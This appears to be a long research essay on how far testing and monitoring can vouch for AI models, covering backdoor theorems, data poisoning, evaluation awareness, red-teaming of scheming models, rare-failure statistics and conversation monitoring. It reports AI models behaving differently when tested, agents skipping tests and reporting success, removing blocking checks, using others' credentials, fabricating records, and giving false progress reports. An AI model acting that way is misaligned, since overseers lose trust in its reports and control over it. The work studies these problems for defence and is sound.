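Planted backdoors may be poor models of behaviour that arises by itself. A planted trigger is usually an exact string that no user would type by accident, and the model learns it from many examples made for the purpose. If a coding agent learns to skip tests whenever it has been failing for hours, it learns this as a side effect of training for something else. That condition is vaguer than an exact string, so testers are more likely to trigger it by chance. But the habit may be tied to something useful, such as persistence, which would make it harder to train away. Experiments with planted triggers can't show which of these differences matters more.

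Older work on classifiers provides some evidence that doesn't depend on deliberately planted behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which is similar to the training data but not used in training. The paper compared networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of training. The networks scored alike on the standard test, but their performance diverged on corrupted photographs and on retinal images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

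A developer who chooses among such networks by their standard scores is in effect choosing at random how the product will behave with the new camera. These were unintended errors by image classifiers, which are very different from an agent concealing what it did. But they show that models with equal scores can behave differently even when nobody has planted the difference. Testing with the new camera would reveal it, and a similar approach worked for the probes that missed attacks in long prompts, but somebody has to think of testing with that camera.

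### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is also a mathematical limit on what testing can reveal about planted backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm is dishonest and wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

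Let Train be the honest training procedure, which returns a classifier h that outputs −1 or 1. The firm uses two procedures of its own. Backdoor returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key bk. Activate uses the key to turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

x′ = Activate(x; bk), with h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if, without the key, no efficient procedure can tell classifiers made by Backdoor from those made by Train. A procedure is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

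Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in how much the bank may look at.

- If the bank can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the firm can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, the same assumption that protects much of the traffic on the internet. Under it, finding even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original is computationally infeasible.
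- If the bank can also inspect the weights and the training data, the firm can still do it, but the proof covers only particular kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, an older and simpler technique than today's deep networks, and the other is a random network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, about lattices in one case and about finding hidden structure in random data in the other, are as hard as specialists believe.

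In the second result, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers can be backdoored undetectably, the firm could deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input can be changed slightly to flip the classifier's answer.

The theorems are about a dishonest trainer with a secret key. They don't show that harmful behaviour can become undetectable by accident, and the stronger theorem doesn't extend to large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't rely on detection, such as having the customer supply the random numbers or adding noise to inputs when the classifier is in use. Adding noise works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be.

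Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the worry further. Most backdoors in research on language models enter through poisoned data: the attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the bad response, and has no other influence on the result. Let S be the attacker's labelled examples, Train(S) the model that results, and B a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input x. Then

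h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a detector of triggers, and it is as accurate as the backdoor itself. A defender who has equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain such a detector. It follows that an attacker cannot use poisoned data alone to plant a trigger that is too hard for anyone else to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

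But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a developer who has never seen the misbehaviour has none. Kaneko expects these examples to come from red-teaming or incident analysis. The result is encouraging for a developer whose monitor has already caught the behaviour several times. Until then, the developer must search for backdoors in other ways, which are part of auditing.

### How often models recognise a test

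During a search task in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote that someone might have inserted an odd sentence to test whether it was paying attention. Researchers have since measured test awareness in several different ways, so their figures are not interchangeable.

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to read its written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. This count is a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model voiced awareness less than its predecessor, yet further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A fall in such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model is less aware of being tested.

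Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models directly. They showed each model transcripts from tests and from real use, followed by up to five questions about where the transcript came from. For a transcript τ and K questions, the score is

P(eval)(τ) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where each v is 1 if the model's answer points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. They summarised the scores as an AUROC, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. They regard their results as an upper bound on what the models would notice unprompted.

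Anthropic also examines its models' internal states for signs that they treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the measure in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treats the situation as a test and this shapes a concrete choice.

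Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a safety test with similar situations from real use of the company's coding tool, Codex.

| What the figure counts | Models | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs whose written reasoning discusses a test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Up to a third of runs in tests for scheming | Li and colleagues, from Apollo Research |
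| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Rose from 20% to 80% during training | Li and colleagues, from the system card |
| The same | Six OpenAI models, 2026 | 57.0% to 83.7% in the test, 4.6% to 23.5% in real use | Infobae |
| Telling test transcripts from real ones when asked | Nine models, 2025 | AUROC up to 0.83, and 0.95 for agents' work | Li and colleagues, from Needham and colleagues |
| The same | Twelve models, 2026 | AUROC 0.76 to 0.89 | Li and colleagues |
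| Audit transcripts in which awareness shapes a choice | Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 | 32%, 35%, 36%, 43% | cheema |

Li and colleagues found that the newest model in each company's family was the best at telling the transcripts apart. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are also better at this than smaller ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six models, and in all of them a probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts.

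Some of these numbers are uncertain. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts from real use, and all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in scores and could change the ranking of the models. How often models say they are being tested also depends heavily on how artificial the test is. The evidence is still clear enough to show that current models can often tell when they are being tested, and that newer ones can tell more often.

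### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test might still behave as it would have otherwise. Developers would like models to do this, and Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

In the OpenAI study, recognising the test appears to have made the models look worse. The test measured whether a model respects warnings, and all six models did so less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models often misread the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, they may have treated the warnings as an attack.

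Here the models behaved worse in tests than in real cases, the opposite of what people usually fear. This should still concern anyone relying on the test, because the score depended partly on what the models thought the tester wanted. However, the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately, and the runs in which a model guessed correctly may have been easier in other ways.

A more direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and change nothing else. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. If this holds up, a clean result on an obvious test is much weaker evidence of good conduct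 elsewhere for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. But peralice used only one task and, because such runs are expensive, tried only the prompt change that had seemed most telling in earlier work. The sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well, which is different from a model working out for itself that the task is a test.

Studies that intervene inside the model support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues cite several in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour.

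Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Opus 4.8, though it considered the trend worth watching. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it decided not to publish full results from three scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had so often said the scenarios were tests that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. In its 2026 Risk Report, the company accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

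cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The objection is fair. The 43% counts transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice, but a reader can't tell whether the model became more careful, less careful or merely more talkative. A developer could learn this by running the same scenarios with awareness raised and lowered and publishing both rates of misbehaviour.

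The other response is to make tests harder to recognise, for instance by building them from real traffic. This helps, but Infobae reports that OpenAI has warned that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations when a simulated tool returns something inconsistent. An environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Another proposal is to have people, with help from AI tools, try to tell the tests from real work. If capable people can't do it, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either. This would be expensive, and it would give assurance only about the typical case. A deployed model might meet a billion real situations, and just one that no tester could plausibly have faked would be enough for it to tell that it isn't being tested.

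### Can red-teaming clear a model of scheming?

All three difficulties are most serious when a model is scheming, meaning that it is deliberately working against its developer's safety measures. In Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, Buck Shlegeris argues that searching for bad behaviour before release might well show that a model is scheming but is very unlikely to show convincingly that it isn't.

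He puts the argument in terms of a Bayes factor, a ratio that measures how far evidence should move someone between two explanations:

K = P(test results if the model isn't scheming) / P(test results if it is)

The odds that a model is innocent after it passes the test are the odds before the test multiplied by K. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, so the odds are 4 to 1 that it is innocent. The developer wants a procedure that blocks 95% of schemers and only 10% of innocent models. An innocent model then passes with probability 0.90 and a schemer with probability 0.05, so K is 0.90/0.05, or 18. Shlegeris rounds this to 20. After a pass, the odds of innocence are 72 to 1, and the chance of scheming is about 1.4%.

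He thinks red-teaming might plausibly achieve a factor of 2. With the same starting suspicion, that leaves odds of 8 to 1 against scheming, or an 11% chance that the model is scheming. Even a method that is right 90% of the time, for both schemers and innocent models, has a factor of only 9. To do better, the developer must be confident that the method has no plausible way to fail.

According to Shlegeris, a capable schemer could behave well whenever it might be under test, or misbehave so rarely that a search of feasible size would miss it. He supposes that a developer might be able to test a thousandth as many inputs as the model will later receive. Adversarial training makes a clean result even weaker evidence, because a model trained on artificial inputs may have learned to recognise them or to be especially careful with them.

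Searching harder creates a different problem. No current model is fully robust, so a determined enough search will find bad behaviour in an innocent model too. Code with a security hole, for example, could be sabotage or a mistake. The developer may be left unsure whether an alarming result means anything, or whether a search that found nothing alarming was good enough. Shlegeris adds that a company could interpret such results however it liked, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

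His argument assumes that the model can work out such a strategy and follow it every time. He considers this fairly likely for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the economy, but concedes that the weakest schemers might be careless and easy to catch. He still recommends some red-teaming, though he advises a rushed but reasonable developer to put three times as much effort into other measures that limit what a scheming model could do.

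Tom Davidson is less pessimistic, arguing that evidence of scheming would probably surface if scheming existed. Weak schemers may play along and do useful work, and developers can then have them build better tests and tools for reading the internals of the next generation. A test that one model has spent a very long time designing should be hard for another to beat on the first attempt, unless the second model is much cleverer.

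Recent experience gives this reply some support. One outside researcher found the change in Fable 5.2's behaviour within days. Infobae reports that auditing agents at OpenAI, with large amounts of computing power, caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and fabricating records. But these models left traces of their misbehaviour, and neither case involved a model with a settled plan to avoid discovery. The cases show that careless misconduct gets discovered, which Shlegeris doesn't dispute.

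Using weaker models as testers is difficult too, because a scheming model asked to write test inputs might, as Shlegeris points out, include signs that they are tests. The developer would need helpers that are either trustworthy or too weak to do this, and the helpers would have to keep pace with the models they test. The jump between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, if it is real, happened between consecutive versions of one product, so tests that were informative for 5.1 could have become misleading for 5.2 before anyone had time to rebuild them.

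On balance, Shlegeris's argument is more convincing for a single round of tests before release, because Davidson's reply depends on evidence accumulating over time and across several models. Their positions are closer on what to do next. When a developer uses an untrusted model to monitor other models, Shlegeris himself recommends red-teaming the monitor throughout its deployment, because testers can then use real inputs instead of inventing them.

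His argument also applies only to scheming. GPT-4o wasn't hiding its flattery, and a coding agent can skip tests out of habit without planning to deceive its developer. If someone has thought to look for faults like these, a realistic test with a good grader can give strong evidence that they are present or absent.

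## How much can a clean test record rule out?

Even with realistic trials and a good grader, a clean record only puts an upper bound on how often a model fails. The bound depends on the number of trials, and with the number developers usually run, a popular model could be within it and still fail many times a day.

### The rule of three

If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record:

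(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

When n tests find no misbehaviour, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

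| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

So 10,000 clean trials are compatible with up to 30,000 failures a day, and it takes about 300 million clean trials to rule out an average of more than one a day. Even an average of one a day means at least one failure on about 63% of days. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries.

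Ten thousand clean trials are still useful evidence. If the coding agent skipped tests in one session in 1,000, the chance of a record that clean would be about 1 in 22,000, but if it skipped them in one session in 50,000, the chance would be 82%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results of a small test and a large one can differ. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

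### When the bound fails

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, that they are independent, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Tests of language models usually break all three assumptions to some degree.

A clean record covers only the kind of use the tester sampled. Suppose every trial of the coding agent lasts twenty minutes, while 1% of real sessions last hours. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound for short sessions is 3 in 10,000, but the agent could be skipping tests in every long session. The overall bound is then slightly over 1%, and more short trials cannot bring it below 1%. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates the same problem.

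Small changes in wording can affect how often a model gives a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get round the safeguards. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer the original wording harmfully about 5 times in a trillion. For the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, the estimate was 1.5 times in 1,000. A tester who used only the original wording would almost certainly see no harmful answers and would not learn that other wordings were riskier.

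Trials are often not fully independent. A developer might produce 10,000 prompts by filling in 100 templates in 100 ways each. If the versions of a template nearly always pass or fail together, the developer effectively has closer to 100 trials than 10,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is closer to 3% than 0.03%.

If a grader recognises only a share r of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 3/(r × n). The bound doubles when r is 0.5, and there is no bound when r is 0, as with sycophancy in OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o. Developers seldom know r for a kind of failure that nobody has described.

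Large tests are also vulnerable to false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce 30,000 flags in 300 million trials, and someone would have to check them all before calling the record clean. In the experiment with 313 requests, the same error rate would have produced at least one apparent failure on 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the grader wrongly flagged Olmo's answers less often than that, but mistakes may account for part of the other models' figures. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such graders can make mistakes.

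### Why a red-team result isn't a failure rate

Red-teamers choose prompts because they expect them to work, so their prompts are nothing like a random sample of what users write. Converting their results into a rate for real use would require a weight for each prompt:

rate in use = average over the red-team's prompts of [ p(x)/q(x) × F(x) ]

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in real use by averaging F(x)p(x)/q(x) over red-team attempts, where p(x) is the chance that a given conversation in real use contains prompt x, q(x) is the chance that a given red-team attempt uses it, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. If red-teamers try a prompt a million times as often as users do, a failure on it counts for a millionth. The average is right only if the red-team has some chance of trying every prompt that would cause a failure in use. *Estimating the Probabilities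 of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any method of red-teaming can yield a rate in this way, as long as someone can compute the weights p(x)/q(x). Nobody can compute them for attacks that a human contractor invents.

Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 attack prompts. If one real conversation in a million resembles those prompts, a service with 100 million conversations a day can expect about 5 such failures daily. If one in 1,000 does, it can expect about 5,000. The test result is the same in both cases. Neither estimate includes failures on ordinary prompts.

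A clean run is just as hard to convert into a failure rate in use, because ordinary users may every day trigger a fault that the red team never tested for. Jones and colleagues describe how automated searches can find failures too rare ever to arise in use, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input. The rates per 1,000 attempts for Anthropic's classifiers therefore help compare versions, but they don't predict how often users will get past them.

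### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures treats a prompt that almost caused a failure like one that never could. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that query. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment:

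1. Draw m queries from the same distribution as real use and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of n queries, extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. The score there is −(log n + b)/a.
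5. Turn that score back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst query in the deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

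Suppose the worst of 100 queries causes a failure once in 1,000 answers, and the worst of 1,000 queries does so once in 100. Along the line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries should cause a failure in about 4.6% of answers, and the worst of 100,000 in about 13%. A developer could make this forecast without seeing any query fail regularly.

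The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more, and compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the typical factor by which each method's forecasts were wrong, calculated from its average error on a logarithmic scale.

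| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | about 20 | about 330 |

A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average error to a factor of 50. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, and underestimates are the worse mistake for safety.

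Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence, because the researchers could calculate it without sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted in three cases out of four whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 different sets of instructions for the model. The average error was 5 percentage points, although a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do with real tools.

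The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change. The method assumes that the straight line continues into a part of the distribution that nobody has sampled. It also needs a named behaviour and some sign of it in the test. If the coding agent never skips a test in a twenty-minute task, all its elicitation probabilities there are zero, and the method has nothing to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to real traffic during deployment, where developers could refine their forecasts as evidence came in.

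### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, had earlier studied the problem in a setting small enough to check the answers. They fed random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or English words, to language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. To measure the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions, then selected tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

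They tried four methods, two of which use importance sampling:

- The token-gradient method makes input tokens more common if they push the model towards the target, treating each position in the input separately. It then reweights the results.
- The random-walk method changes one input token at a time and favours changes that raise the target's score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter together.
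- Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share that would produce the target.
- The Gaussian method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and reads off the chance that the gap closes.

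Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true rate p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and larger for an underestimate than for an overestimate by the same factor. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
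| Gaussian | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it can miss whatever red-teaming would miss. Quadratic Logit Decomposition doesn't need such inputs. Wu and Hilton illustrate the advantage with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate how often the code will appear by treating the output as random. An estimator like this might one day estimate the probability of a failure whose trigger nobody can find. This early version was less accurate than importance sampling even with many more samples, because it assumes that two parts of the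 model's activations are independent, and they aren't really.

The published losses also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods on the same models without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high.

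Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-billion event might be split into nine stages, with one case in ten passing each stage. The method keeps the activations that pass a stage, varies them, and tests the new set on the next stage. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered than those of Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which still scored better when the loss penalised underestimates heavily. The behaviour tested was again a single token from a very small model.

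Angell and colleagues estimate failure rates for whole answers from larger models. They add a vector to the model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample its answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. For a given query, 500 answers can be enough to estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and the method generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It estimates the rate for one query at a time, so the saving doesn't directly reduce the 300 million trials needed in ordinary use. It also requires the model's weights and a judge that recognises the failure.

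The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the unsafe version rarely produces some of the original's failures, the few it does produce can receive enormous weights, and the estimate can become unstable or collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards half-written answers that look more likely to end in failure.

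### The same problem in safety engineering

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that some systems had to average less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of testing on one copy.

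In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that statistical testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix faults, would still require excessive testing. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise judged many of these requirements to be near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 has since recognised that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate through probabilistic testing.

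Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately written programs failing independently. Developers who pair a model with a monitor make a similar assumption if they multiply the two failure rates. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions and the monitor misses one case in 10,000, the product is one undetected case in 100 million sessions. This figure is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the cases that arise in practice than the ones used to measure its miss rate. A monitor built from a similar model may share the first model's blind spots.

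A popular language model accumulates trials from real use much faster than life-critical software does. A service with 100 million conversations a day reaches 300 million in three days. But the count restarts whenever the developer changes the model, and a conversation counts as a clean trial only if a person or automated monitor examines it and would recognise a failure.

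## What can be learned from reading a deployed model's conversations and actions?

A popular service produces far more conversations than its staff could read, so developers have other models do most of the reading. Developers still have to decide which conversations those models should examine closely. They can look for users whose mood gets worse, group similar conversations, replay old conversations through a new model before its release, or follow an agent's actions step by step. Most of the published detail comes from OpenAI's accounts of its own systems.

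### Looking for unhappy users

Sheahan searches for points where a user's mood worsened, on the idea that people react, sometimes without realising it, when an assistant fails them. When a judge model attributes the change to the assistant, it writes a diagnosis with quotations as evidence. Models then group the diagnoses by theme and summarise each group.

The judge works without a list of faults to look for. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

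In one of these conversations, the assistant repeatedly promised to work on something in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, told it to hurry and asked where the work was. The assistant then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it couldn't do the job. The judge worked out from these contradictions that the promises had been false. A test with only one question and one answer would have shown just a polite promise.

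Sheahan checked the grouped diagnoses against what people already knew about three models, and they matched. Tone accounted for a larger share of the problems with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, which fits users' complaints that GPT-5 was less warm. GPT-5.1 also followed instructions better than GPT-5. These differences are common enough for many users to have noticed them, so the check is weaker evidence about rare faults.

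Sheahan also compared three OpenAI models as judges on conversations that human experts had labelled. Each judge rated the severity of any fault from 0 to 7, and its detection was scored by F1, which combines two of the measures defined earlier:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 did best on both severity and F1, followed by o3 and then o1, mainly because the better judges missed fewer problems. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for this work. GPT-5 had written some of the answers it judged.

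### Users who stay content

Finding violations twice as often is useful, but it leaves most of them elsewhere unless a great many conversations go badly. Let s be the share of conversations in which sentiment worsens. If those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, their share of all conversations with violations is

2s / (1 + s)

If users become unhappy in 10% of conversations, a perfect judge that read only those conversations would catch 18% of the misbehaviour. It would catch half only if users became unhappy in a third of all conversations.

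OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o caused some harm that pleased the user. Sheahan's search might have found users whom the update made angrier during the conversation. But a user flattered into a rash decision would probably have left in a good mood, and might have given the answer a thumbs-up. The search would therefore have caught some of the damage but missed the harm that also distorted OpenAI's user ratings.

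Harm to other people is just as easy to miss. One user wanted to make a girl they liked cry, and the assistant gave increasingly manipulative advice. The judge found the conversation because the user grew anxious about getting a reply. If the girl had answered, the user might have been delighted, and the search would have had no distress to detect. In another case, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge found it because it mistook the pleas in the message for the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

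The coding agent that skips a test and reports success is harder to catch with this method than any of these cases. Its user thanks it and closes the session. If the user discovers the fault a week later, they may complain in a different conversation or not at all. To estimate how much the method misses, a developer would also have to examine a random sample of conversations in which the user seemed satisfied.

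### Grouping similar conversations and choosing which to read

Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, was an early attempt to find patterns in large numbers of conversations without having people read them. A language model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a model gave each group a title and description. Analysts saw the groups, except those below a minimum size, which Clio left out to protect people's privacy.

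Grouping conversations this way can reveal a use of the model that nobody had thought to ask about, if enough people share it. It is poorly suited to finding skipped tests, which would be scattered across thousands of coding sessions about different programs. A summary of what each user wanted would place those sessions among the ordinary ones. Sheahan's method also groups conversations, but only after a judge has diagnosed a fault, so its groups consist of things the assistant did wrong.

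LASER is a more recent OpenAI method for choosing what to read. The letters stand for Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively, and OpenAI says that it combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the most valuable data for evaluating safety. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, and a logistic classifier is a very cheap formula that turns such a list into a probability:

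p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the embedding, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels some conversations, the classifier learns from the labels and scores the rest, and the reasoning model then reads the most promising ones.

Using a classifier to choose which conversations to read could greatly reduce the reading needed to find a fault. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations contain a particular fault, and reviewers can read 10,000. A random sample of that size would contain 0.1 cases on average. If a classifier places half of the cases in the top-scoring 1%, 10,000 conversations drawn at random from that group would contain about five.

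A sample chosen in this way overstates how common the fault is, but the developer can correct for that with importance sampling. Unlike a red team's attacks, these conversations have known odds of selection, so a fault found in a conversation that had a 10% chance of being selected counts as ten faults. Conversations with low scores must keep some chance of selection, or the search will keep finding faults like those the reasoning model has already recognised.

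### Replaying old conversations through a new model

All the methods so far find a fault after it has reached a user. A production evaluation, which OpenAI also calls deployment simulation, uses real conversations before the release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, Y. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
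2. Have the new model, X, write the next reply.
3. Have an automated audit search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Use a fixed grader for each known kind of misbehaviour to measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for X's release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare.

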